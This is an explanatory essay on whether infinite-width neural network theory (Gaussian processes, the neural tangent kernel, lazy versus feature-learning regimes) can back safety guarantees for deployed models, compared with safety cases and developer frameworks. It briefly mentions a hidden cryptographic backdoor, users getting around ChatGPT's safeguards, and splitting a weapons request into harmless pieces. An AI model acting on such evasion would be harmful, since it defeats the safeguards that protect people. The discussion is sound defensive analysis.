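# Whether infinite-limit theories of neural networks can support safety guarantees

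## What the infinite-width limit of a network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. The networks behind current AI systems have hundreds of billions of weights, too many for anyone to follow individually. Some theorists therefore study an idealised network with infinitely many neurons in each layer, because its behaviour follows equations simple enough to solve. Certain arguments for the safety of AI systems rest on theorems about these idealised networks, for example that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's decision, or that a dangerous output is rarer than some stated probability. Such an argument applies to a trained, finite network only to the extent that it behaves like the infinite one.

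### Layers, weights and training

The simplest design is the fully connected feedforward network. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each neuron in the first layer has its own weight for each input number. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function called the nonlinearity to the total. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Most networks also add an adjustable constant, the bias, to each total, but this doesn't affect the arguments about width. The total before the nonlinearity is the neuron's pre-activation, and the result after it is the activation. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's activations, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations.

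Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Their activations are the network's internal description of an input, which researchers call its features or representations. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) lists equivalents of width in other designs: the number of channels in convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer in transformers, which are used for language models.

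For one hidden layer of width n, the whole network is

f(x) = (1/√n) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

where w₁ stands for the input weights of the first neuron, φ for the nonlinearity, and a₁ for the weight that the output gives to that neuron. The factor 1/√n looks like bookkeeping, but a good deal of the disagreement over infinite-width theory comes down to it.

Initialization sets the weights to random numbers before training, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered at zero. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones, often half the squared difference. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the moves.

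Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that anyone who trains a network can record every weight and every gradient, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. They argue for taking limits by comparing networks with gases. Physicists derive the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, for an infinite number of particles, and the law still describes real parcels of gas accurately. Many theorists hope for the same with networks. Simon and colleagues call this hope the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to an infinite model, much as a calculation on a grid approximates the exact solution of a differential equation. They add that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. The gas law describes bulk quantities and doesn't give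 the path of any molecule, and Simon and colleagues likewise foresee a theory that favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

### Why an untrained wide network is a Gaussian process

The oldest infinite-width result concerns networks before any training. For one input x and fresh random weights, the n terms in the sum above are independent random numbers with the same distribution and an average of zero. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of their sum gets closer to a bell curve as n grows, whatever the distribution of a single term. The sum's typical size grows only like √n, because terms of opposite sign cancel. For example, ten thousand terms of size 1 add up to something like 100. The formula divides by √n to keep the output's typical size around 1 at every width.

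Now take two inputs, x and x′. The same neurons feed both outputs, so the outputs are correlated, and a version of the central limit theorem for several quantities makes them jointly Gaussian. The same goes for any finite collection of inputs. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. When its average is zero, a single function of two inputs specifies it completely, the covariance, or kernel:

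K(x, x′) = average over random w of φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)

(for output weights of variance 1). A large value for two images means that a randomly drawn network tends to give them similar outputs.

Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the mid-1990s. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri et al., 2017) extended the result to deep networks by induction. When the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, each pre-activation in the second layer is a Gaussian process, independent of the others. A weighted sum of the second layer's outputs is then also a sum of independent terms, so the argument repeats for each later layer. At each step, the covariance for a pair of inputs x and x′ depends only on three numbers from the layer before: the variance at x, the variance at x′, and the covariance between them. It can therefore be calculated without tracking individual weights. The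 randomness comes from initialization, so the theorem describes the population of networks one would get by drawing the weights repeatedly, but does not determine which function any one of them computes.

Theorists have also worked out how fast finite networks approach this limit. With Gaussian weights, the pre-activations in the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, and only the output needs the limit to become Gaussian. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) collected the known rates in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*. A typical bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. That bound covers a fixed list of inputs and weakens as the list gets longer. For polynomial nonlinearities and k inputs, it is of order √(k/n), so a list with ten times as many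 inputs needs a network ten times as wide to keep the same bound. Wiederhold and colleagues removed this dependence by measuring the error per input, and obtained a 1/√n bound on the largest gap anywhere in a bounded region. Their result applies only to networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial nonlinearity, which rules out ReLU.

The bounds are much weaker for ReLU. Only one whole-region bound in the comparison covers it, a 2023 result by Balasubramanian and colleagues for inputs on a sphere. For a network with one hidden layer of width n and inputs of d coordinates, the bound shrinks at best like n to the power −1/(8d − 2). With 100 coordinates the exponent is about −1/800, so making the network a million times wider tightens the bound by less than 2 per cent. The true gap may be far smaller, since this is an upper bound. But a guarantee has to cover inputs that were not listed in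 advance, and the proven rates are weakest for those inputs.

Whether the weights themselves are Gaussian matters less. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives explicit bounds for networks with non-Gaussian weights, and *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) recovers the 1/√n rate at a single input for any independent, identically distributed weights without too many extreme values.

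### Linearization

To analyze how the weights change during training, theorists use a second simplification, a linear approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent. For example, f(θ) = θ² has value 1 and slope 2 at θ = 1. For a step of 0.01, the tangent predicts 1.02, and the true value is 1.0201. For a step of 0.5, it predicts 2, and the true value is 2.25. The error in this example is the square of the step, so a step 50 times longer makes the error 2,500 times larger. The tangent is a good approximation when the step is short compared with the distance over which the slope changes noticeably.

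A network has billions of weights in place of a single θ, but the recipe is the same. Write θ₀ for all the weights at initialization and ∇f(x; θ₀) for the gradient, the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to each weight. The linearized network is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The model is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input, so it can still represent complicated functions of an image. The slopes act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much each one counts. This is linear regression with an unusual set of variables, and statisticians understand linear regression very well.

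### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the network makes an error on one training example x′: its output is f(x′) and the target is y′. One step of gradient descent on the squared loss changes the weights by −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′; θ). To find the effect on the output at some other input x, multiply this change by the slopes at x. To first order, the output at x moves by −η (f(x′) − y′) Θ(x, x′), where

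Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

This Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is the sum, over all the weights, of the output's sensitivity to each weight at x times its sensitivity to the same weight at x′. If the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same direction, Θ is large, and correcting the network on x′ also moves its output at x in the same direction. If Θ is zero, the step doesn't change the output at x. For example, if the output at x′ is too low by 0.5, Θ(x, x′) is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the output at x rises by 0.15.

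With many training examples the effects add up, and for very small steps the outputs follow

rate of change of f(x) = −η × sum over examples i of Θ(x, xᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

This equation holds at any moment of training for a network of any width, as long as its output is differentiable with respect to its weights. But Θ depends on the current weights, so it changes during training, and its initial value is not enough to predict its later values. Researchers call Θ the empirical NTK when it is computed from the actual weights of a finite network.

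Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, for infinitely wide networks with the 1/√n factors and a smooth nonlinearity, every random draw of the initial weights gives the same kernel, and this kernel stays constant over any fixed stretch of training. It depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. The equation above then has constant coefficients and an exact solution. For squared loss, the training errors decay exponentially at rates set by the kernel, faster for some patterns of error across the examples than for others.

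The outcome of training is then kernel regression, an old statistical method. Averaged over initializations, the prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with coefficients that depend only on the kernel. One can therefore calculate this average for any input without training a network. Individual networks vary around the average because they start from different functions. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived this variation and proved that, below a certain learning rate, a sufficiently wide finite network stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearized version throughout training. On a toy problem, fitting a noisy sine curve, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Tangents* that a hundred trained networks of width 2,048 agreed closely with the infinite one.

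### Why the scale of the output decides whether features change

A network can learn while its kernel stays fixed because small changes to many weights add up. At initialization, the n terms of the output sum have random signs and mostly cancel, but gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so the changes to the terms don't cancel. If every term changes by the same amount, each needs to change by only 1/n to change the output by 1.

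With a factor of 1/√n, moving each weight by δ changes the output by √n × δ. To change the output by about 1, each weight needs to move by only about 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n is 10,000. Since the weights start at a size of about 1, this is a shift of roughly one per cent, and the activation of each hidden neuron barely changes. With a factor of 1/n, the output changes by only δ, so each weight must move by about 1, as much as its starting size, and the activations change with it.

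As in the θ² example, the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the step. In the first case, each of the n steps has a square of order 1/n, so their sum times the factor 1/√n gives an error of order 1/√n, again about 0.01 at a width of 10,000. In the second case, the error is of order 1 at any width, as large as the change itself. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved a bound with the same two scalings for networks with one hidden layer. They called training that stays close to the linearized path lazy; it is also called the kernel regime. The opposite is feature learning, or the rich regime. According to Simon and colleagues, all definitions of feature learning require at least that the hidden activations on a given input move away from their initial values.

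There are two mathematically valid infinite-width limits. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares the lazy limit to a material that responds to a small push without rearranging its internal structure. The 1/n factor and a larger learning rate lead to the mean-field limit, where neurons do rearrange. For deep networks, the corresponding set of scaling rules is the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

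Chizat and colleagues showed that width itself is not the cause of laziness. Almost any model with adjustable parameters becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. In the θ² example, subtracting 1 makes the output start at zero. According to the tangent, a step of 0.625 should then produce an output of 1.25, but it produces 1.64. If the function is multiplied by 100, the step needed is only 0.00625, and it produces 1.254. The function still has one parameter and differs only in scale, but the larger scale makes a tiny step sufficient. In a wide network with the 1/√n factor, many small coordinated changes have the same effect as the multiplier.

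Some researchers object to the phrase "no feature learning" for the lazy limit. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that individual activations barely move while their collective change is significant. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) ran experiments in which the total change across a layer did not vanish as the width grew, and proved that the last hidden layer does not stay constant. This is consistent with the count above. If n activations each move by 1/√n, the vector of changes has a length of about 1 at any width. But the vector of activations has a length of about √n, so the change relative to the layer goes to zero. Whether this counts as feature learning depends on whether one cares about the total change or the relative change.

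It is hard to decide which limit applies to a given network, because a limit is a property of a sequence of networks and one finite network can belong to several sequences. Atanasov and colleagues widened the same width-64 image classifier in two ways, once by the rules that lead to the kernel regime and once by μP. Widening raised the test loss under the kernel-regime rules and lowered it under μP.

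Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, also describes a continuum between the two limits. The length of the change in a hidden layer grows with the width n as n to the power r, where r = 0 gives the NTK limit and r = 1/2 gives μP. At infinite width every value of r below 1/2 is lazy, but at finite width the behaviour changes gradually with r. With r = 1/4 and a width of 10,000, the change is about a tenth of the layer's size, ignoring constants, although this ratio falls to zero in the infinite-width limit.

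The default settings in most deep learning software do not correspond to any value of r. Karkada uses a scaling argument to predict that networks with these settings become unstable when they are wide enough, and this happened in an experiment with an image classifier at a high learning rate. These networks train without trouble at moderate widths and learning rates, which Karkada takes as a sign that ordinary networks may behave more like μP networks than like lazy ones.

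## The argument from a limit theorem to a safe model

A limit theorem describes networks that nobody can build. To get from the theorem to a claim about a deployed model, an argument needs five premises:

1. The safety property holds in the limit.
2. The deployed model is close to the limit.
3. The property survives a gap of that size.
4. The theorem's data, loss and optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) match the ones the developer used.
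5. The formal property is what people mean by "safe".

Suppose a network scores requests to a chatbot, and the chatbot refuses every request that scores above zero. The developer wants to show that all requests for help with a biological weapon score above zero, however they are worded. The first premise needs a proof that the infinitely wide network gives all such requests positive scores. The developer can at least attempt this proof in the kernel regime, because the limit has an exact solution there. The second premise needs a bound on the distance between the limit and this particular network, or a measurement of that distance, at the network's actual width and at the end of training. For the third, the developer has to compare that distance with the margin, which here is how far the limit's scores are above zero.

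The fourth premise requires checking the training process against the theorem's assumptions, and language model training differs from them in many ways. The exact solution holds for squared loss, very small steps and a fixed set of examples. Developers of language models mostly use a different loss, larger steps, and optimizers that adjust the step size separately for each weight. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs determine what it learns from next. Simon and colleagues note that most optimization settings also have a limit. For example, gradient descent approaches a smooth path called gradient flow as the learning rate goes to zero. An argument that takes several limits at once has to account for how far actual training is from each one.

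No theorem about networks can establish the fifth premise. Even if the network scored every request correctly, a user could still get help with a weapon by splitting the project into harmless-looking questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a mathematical model of the outside world, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. Harm depends on what happens after the output. The paper also warns that measurable stand-ins for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes for them.

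### Convergence at each input and convergence everywhere

Even a complete proof of convergence can leave the second and third premises without support. Let w stand for the width, and consider the function

f_w(x) = 1 if x lies strictly between 0 and 1/w, and 0 otherwise

At x = 0.01, the function equals 1 for every width below 100 and 0 from then on. At any other positive x, it likewise becomes 0 once w reaches 1/x, and at zero or below it is always 0. So f_w tends to 0 at every fixed x, which is called pointwise convergence. But at every finite width the function still equals 1 somewhere. At a width of one million, for example, it equals 1 at x = 0.0000005. Uniform convergence requires the largest gap between f_w and its limit, over all inputs, to shrink to zero, and here that gap is always 1. The same is true of a continuous spike of height 1 over the same interval, so the failure doesn't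 depend on the jump in the function.

If the value 1 stands for a dangerous output, the limit is safe, but every finite model has a dangerous input. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model of width w fails at a rate of 1/w, so widening it improves the average-case claim but never makes the worst-case claim true. At a width of 10,000, a thousand random tests miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time, but an attacker who knows where to look needs only one attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a possible counterpart in real models, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) planted so that finding it without the trigger is cryptographically hard.

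Uniform convergence and a margin are enough to guarantee refusal in the chatbot example. Suppose the limit gives every request for a biological weapon a score of at least 0.3, and the real network's score is within 0.1 of the limit's on all of them. Then the real score is at least 0.2 and the chatbot refuses. With pointwise convergence, the developer knows only that some width is sufficient for any finite list of requests, and an attacker can choose a wording that isn't on the list. Certificates against poisoning (tampering with training examples) need the same uniform convergence and margin when researchers compute them for an infinite network and apply them to a finite one. The whole-region bounds that Wiederhold and colleagues collected are uniform, but they concern networks before training.

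Some properties do not survive even uniform convergence. As w grows, the function sin(w²x)/w converges uniformly to zero, but its maximum slope is w. At w = 100, it stays within 0.01 of zero but has slopes of up to 100. A theorem that the limit's score changes slowly with the input would therefore not bound the slopes of a finite network, however close the two scores are. The refusals would still be safe in this case, because the score can't move by more than 0.02. So a developer who needs a guarantee about decisions should look for a theorem about scores and margins rather than slopes.

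### Why a small overall error can hide a large rise in rare failures

Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a safety claim about them is often a claim about a probability. Suppose a theorem shows that the probability of a dangerous output is one in a million in the limit. Suppose also that the real model's output distribution is within 0.01 of the limit's in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. The probability of a dangerous output can then differ by up to 0.01, so these assumptions guarantee only that the real failure rate is at most 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about one in a hundred. At a million requests a day, that bound permits an average of 10,001 failures a day, compared with one in the limit.

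The two assumptions allow a model whose failure rate is close to the bound. For example, a model that behaves like the limit 99 per cent of the time and gives a dangerous output the other 1 per cent has a failure rate of 0.01000099. The assumptions also allow a model that never fails. The limit's own failure rate hardly affects the bound, which would be 0.01 even if the limit never failed.

Supporting a failure rate of about one in a million requires an approximation error about that small. If the error were exactly 1/√n, where n is the width, a width of 10,000 would give an error of 0.01, and an error of one in a million would take a trillion neurons per layer. A bound on the relative error would be far more useful. If no event were more than twice as likely in the real model as in the limit, and the limit's failure rate were one in a million, the real model's would be at most two in a million.

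The central limit theorem, on which the Gaussian process limit depends, gives no such relative bound in general. For example, the sum of 100 independent, exponentially distributed waiting times, each averaging one minute, has a mean of 100 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. For any threshold, the Gaussian approximation to the probability of exceeding it is within about 0.013 of the true value. But for a threshold of 150 minutes, the approximation gives about 0.3 in a million, while the true probability is about 6 in a million, 20 times higher. Mechanistic estimates, which researchers compute from a network's weights without running it on sampled inputs, try to estimate the probability of such rare events in the actual network.

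### Unknown constants and two kinds of probability

The calculation with 1/√n assumed a known constant. A gap "of order 1/√n" is at most C/√n for some constant C once n is large enough. At a width of 10,000, the gap is at most 0.01 if C = 1, but if C = 1,000 the bound is 10, which places no restriction on a difference between two probabilities. The constant can depend on everything the theorem holds fixed, such as the depth, the number of training examples and the length of training, and many proofs never compute it. A researcher can conclude from such a rate that wider networks will eventually be closer to the limit, but a developer with one network of a given width needs an explicit bound, with a number or a formula for C and the widths it covers. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* gives explicit bounds, but only for untrained networks.

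If a theorem holds "with probability 99 per cent", it also matters whether the probability is over the random initial weights or over the inputs. Suppose 100 networks differ only in their initial weights. If 99 never fail and one fails on every input, a developer who picks one at random has a 99 per cent chance of getting one that never fails, and a few tests would expose the bad one. If each network instead fails on its own 1 per cent of inputs, the overall failure rate is the same, but whichever network the developer picks will fail on some inputs.

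Many infinite-width results bound the probability, over initializations, of a large error at one fixed input. Adding these probabilities bounds the chance of a large error on at least one of several inputs. If the probability is one in a million at each input, the chance of a large error somewhere among a thousand inputs is at most one in a thousand. For a million inputs the bound reaches 1 and is useless, and a chatbot's users can write far more than a million different requests. Proofs that cover a whole region of inputs usually also need information about how fast the function can change between neighbouring inputs.

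### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists accept the Discretization Hypothesis without an explicit bound on how close practical networks are to a limit. Simon and colleagues, who named the hypothesis, take it to mean that finite size typically makes a network perform worse while saving data, time, memory and computation. To refute it, they say, someone would have to show that finite size has a general benefit that can't be had any other way.

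The argument depends heavily on the last condition. The image classifier of Atanasov and colleagues got worse when they widened it by the kernel-regime rules, so finite size was a benefit relative to that limit. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the classifier improved when they widened it by the μP rules. The benefit was presumably feature learning, which the μP limit also has. In science, it is reasonable to respond to such a result by switching to a better limit. But a safety argument has to name one limit, because the proof of the safety property applies only to that limit.

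The proposed test also measures performance rather than safety. Suppose the limit classifies 99.0 per cent of requests correctly and the real network 98.9 per cent. This would fit the hypothesis well, but the additional errors could be spread evenly over all requests or could all occur on requests for biological weapons. The hypothesis therefore gives some support to the premise that the model is close to the limit, if "close" refers to average performance, but almost none to the premise that a particular safety property of the limit also holds for the model.

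Simon and colleagues openly prefer averages, arguing that the quantities most likely to follow simple laws are aggregates over many weights and examples, such as the test loss. They want the theory's scope to be stated explicitly, and they expect it to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", which they accept in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. They also list rigorous foundations for AI safety work among the theory's goals. An average-case theory could contribute to safety without a worst-case bound, by identifying which quantities matter and by supporting interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

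The comparison with gases shows why average-case laws are good enough for some safety-critical engineering. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and relative fluctuations in a quantity like pressure shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of molecules, to less than one part in 100 billion. An engineer can therefore design a gas tank using the average law alone. By the same rule, relative fluctuations in a network of 10,000 neurons would be about 1 per cent. Some users of a chatbot also search for inputs on which it fails, whereas nobody arranges the molecules in a tank to make it burst.

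### What proponents of safety guarantees ask for

Dalrymple and colleagues want high-stakes AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, and they argue that testing alone can't provide one. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users circumvented its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound. They also see a role for the kind of theory that infinite limits might supply. They suggest that a rigorous account of how networks generalise could justify extrapolating from tests on a limited set of situations to a broader one. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per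 decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition accepts an "asymptotic guarantee" as one form of assurance, which could include limit theorems. For a strong guarantee, however, they require a verifier at level 8 or above on a scale from 0 to 10. A level 6 verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time, and at level 9 the true probability of failure is never higher than the stated one. A convergence rate with an unknown constant falls short for the same reason as level 6, because it guarantees success eventually but gives no way to tell how far off it is now.

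Increasing a network's width also differs from running a verifier for longer. A longer run tells the developer more about the same model, but a wider network has to be trained as a new model, which leaves the old one no closer to the limit. For an infinite-width result to reach level 9, someone would need an explicit bound on the gap between the trained network, at its actual size, and the infinite-width limit, and would need to add that bound to the failure probability.

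Dalrymple and colleagues treat errors in the world model this way. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37 per cent. An approximation error that looks harmless for a single output can therefore ruin a guarantee for a system that acts many times.

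Safety cases set a more flexible standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes an organised argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. The method comes from other industries, and Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case can combine several kinds of imperfect evidence and doesn't have to contain a theorem. A limit theorem that doesn't guarantee safety might still be useful in one, for instance as a reason to expect a test result to hold for a larger model.

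Feakins and colleagues argue that existing safety cases for AI rely too much on the failure to find problems in a finished model. Aircraft, they argue, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. This criticism partly favours theory, since a theorem about how training shapes a network would be evidence about the design. But Feakins and colleagues also require a safety case to fit a given application and environment and to cover the system's whole life, up to its retirement. A theorem about a network trained once on fixed data covers a small part of that.

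They also object to a published template that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A developer would make the same mistake by citing a limit theorem as evidence that a deployed model is robust. The four premises that follow the theorem make up the missing argument, and each needs its own support.

### What developers' published documents rely on

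The documents AI developers have published about their safety decisions rely mainly on tests and safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It reported that most of the policies describe levels of dangerous capability, which developers compare with the results of model evaluations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on which safeguards achieve that, so the standard is a judgement rather than a numerical bound.

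OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains more fully how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI combines evaluations, attempts by human experts to provoke failures, outside consultation and safety margins into what it calls a holistic judgement. It describes its routine evaluations as measuring proxies for risk, and treats the capabilities found in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The framework's account of how the company analyses, accepts and mitigates risks does not draw on infinite-limit theory.

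OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That concern also applies to limit theorems, because they assume that larger networks approach a fixed and simpler behaviour.

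According to 卜's news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines ask for documentation that covers training for alignment, the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. The news report mentions no theorems about training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* summarised the company's approach as model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

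Theorists have not yet given developers much that they could use here. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of large language models, lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges. If a developer wanted to use a limit theorem, OpenAI's governance framework already has a suitable place to record the theorem's assumptions. When the company accepts a risk, it must record why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may stop holding. For a limit theorem, those conditions would include the network's width, the optimizer, the training data and the range of inputs the proof covers.

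## The kernel regime and networks trained from scratch

Developers who want to base a safety argument on a limit theorem will probably try the kernel regime first, because the limit can be solved exactly there. Some researchers have proved how wide a network must be to come close to the exact solution, and others have trained ordinary networks and compared them with that solution.

### The theorem and its formula

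From here on, n is the number of training examples, m the width and L the depth. Jacot and colleagues, who proved that the NTK of an infinitely wide network is fixed, also showed how to compute it layer by layer:

kernel for L + 1 layers = (kernel for L layers) × (slope term) + (covariance term)

The slope term is the average product of the nonlinearity's slopes at the two inputs. The covariance term is the covariance of the untrained network's Gaussian process and represents what the last layer's weights learn. The product that includes the slope term represents what the earlier layers learn.

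Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel keeps this value during training in the limit of infinite width, with n, L and the training time held fixed. Their proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU, but they suspect that the result holds without this assumption.

With a constant kernel and squared loss, training to convergence leads to a single formula. In the form that Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) give in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, the trained output at any input x is

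f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, X is the list of training inputs and y is the list of their labels. Θ(X, X) is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training examples, and Θ(x, X) is the list of kernel values between x and each of them. Suppose there is only one training example, x′, and the initial output at x′ is 0.5 too low, Θ(x, x′) is 3 and Θ(x′, x′) is 4. Training then raises the output at x by 3/4 of 0.5, or 0.375. With many examples, the inverse matrix corrects for overlap between them, so that two nearly identical training images don't count twice.

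Θ(X, X) has an inverse only if its smallest eigenvalue is above zero, in which case training can correct every pattern of error across the examples. Jacot and colleagues proved that this eigenvalue is above zero when the inputs are distinct and of equal length and the nonlinearity isn't a polynomial.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the empirical kernel matrix directly controls how a finite network's error on a fixed dataset decays. Approximating this matrix with the infinite-width kernel requires the two to be close at the start and stay close until training ends.

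### How wide the proofs require a network to be

The second approximation is harder. The kernel changes as the weights move away from their starting values, so a proof has to show that training finishes before they have moved far. In one theorem that Wenger and colleagues tested, the relevant distance is three times the size of the initial error divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue. If the error on each example is about 1, the combined error for n examples is about √n, which is 4 for 16 examples and 224 for 50,000. The smallest eigenvalue also shrinks when some examples closely resemble each other. More data therefore increases this distance, and the network has to be wider for its kernel to stay nearly constant over it.

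*A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares its proofs with earlier ones by Zou and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, Zou and Gu, and Huang and Yau. Some of these proofs guarantee only that training reaches almost zero error. They do this by showing that the weights stay near their starting values. Others guarantee that the network stays close to its kernel. The last column of the table gives the power of n calculated for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, and leaves out constants, depth and all other factors.

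| Proof | Guarantee | Required width grows as | Power of n for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2018 | near-zero training error | n²⁶L³⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹²² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | near-zero training error | n²⁴L¹² | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu, 2019 | near-zero training error | n⁸L¹² | 3.9 × 10³⁷ |
| Huang and Yau, 2020 | closeness to the kernel | n³ × an exponential in L | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
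| Noy and colleagues | near-zero training error | n²L | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Noy and colleagues | closeness to the kernel, for gated networks | n × other factors | 50,000 |

For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, even the n³ in Huang and Yau's result comes to 125 trillion neurons in every layer, while the widest networks that Noy and colleagues trained on that dataset had 15,000.

The practical-looking result in the last row depends on an unusual design, the gated network. Training an ordinary ReLU network changes which neurons are active for which inputs. In a gated network, a separate set of random weights determines this in advance, and training never changes it. Noy and colleagues can convert a trained gated network into an ordinary ReLU network, but the outputs are identical only on the training examples, and a safety claim is mostly about other inputs. The "other factors" in the required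 width are the number of input values, the square of the number of outputs and the cube of the depth. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training examples, 3,072 input values and 10 outputs, the required width is about 15 billion times the cube of the depth, again ignoring constants.

Wenger and colleagues also mention a result by Bowman and Montúfar that needs a width of only about n, the number of training examples, because it assumes training stops at a certain time. Most networks are narrower than even that. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that the kernel equivalence applies when the width is much larger than n, and that the opposite is true of nearly all practical networks.

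These widths are sufficient, but a narrower network might still behave like its kernel. Noy and colleagues tested whether training needs the full n²L width in their theorem, using 100 artificial examples and four-layer networks. At that width, all five runs reached zero error, and none of the narrower networks did. They concede that much smaller learning rates might have let narrower networks succeed. Real image data is easier to fit. The networks of Vyas and colleagues reached zero training error on it with as few as 16 channels. The proofs therefore don't establish whether a developer's ordinary network is in the kernel regime, so the second premise depends on measurements.

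### Narrow networks with a large output scale

A large multiplier on the output makes even a narrow network lazy, as the θ² example illustrated. Chizat and colleagues derived a quantity, κ, that indicates in advance whether training will be lazy. For squared loss it is

κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

Training stays close to the linearized path when κ is much smaller than 1. In the θ² example, the slope and curvature are both 2 and the target is 1.25, so κ is 1.25 × 2 / 4 = 0.625. The overshoot was 31 per cent. Multiplying the function by 100 reduces κ to 0.00625 and the overshoot to 0.3 per cent.

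Chizat and colleagues also proved an explicit bound, valid at any width, on the gap between a network and its linearized version. The bound is inversely proportional to the multiplier but grows with the square of the number of training steps. Another of their theorems gives a bound that doesn't depend on training time, provided the model has enough parameters to fit every example.

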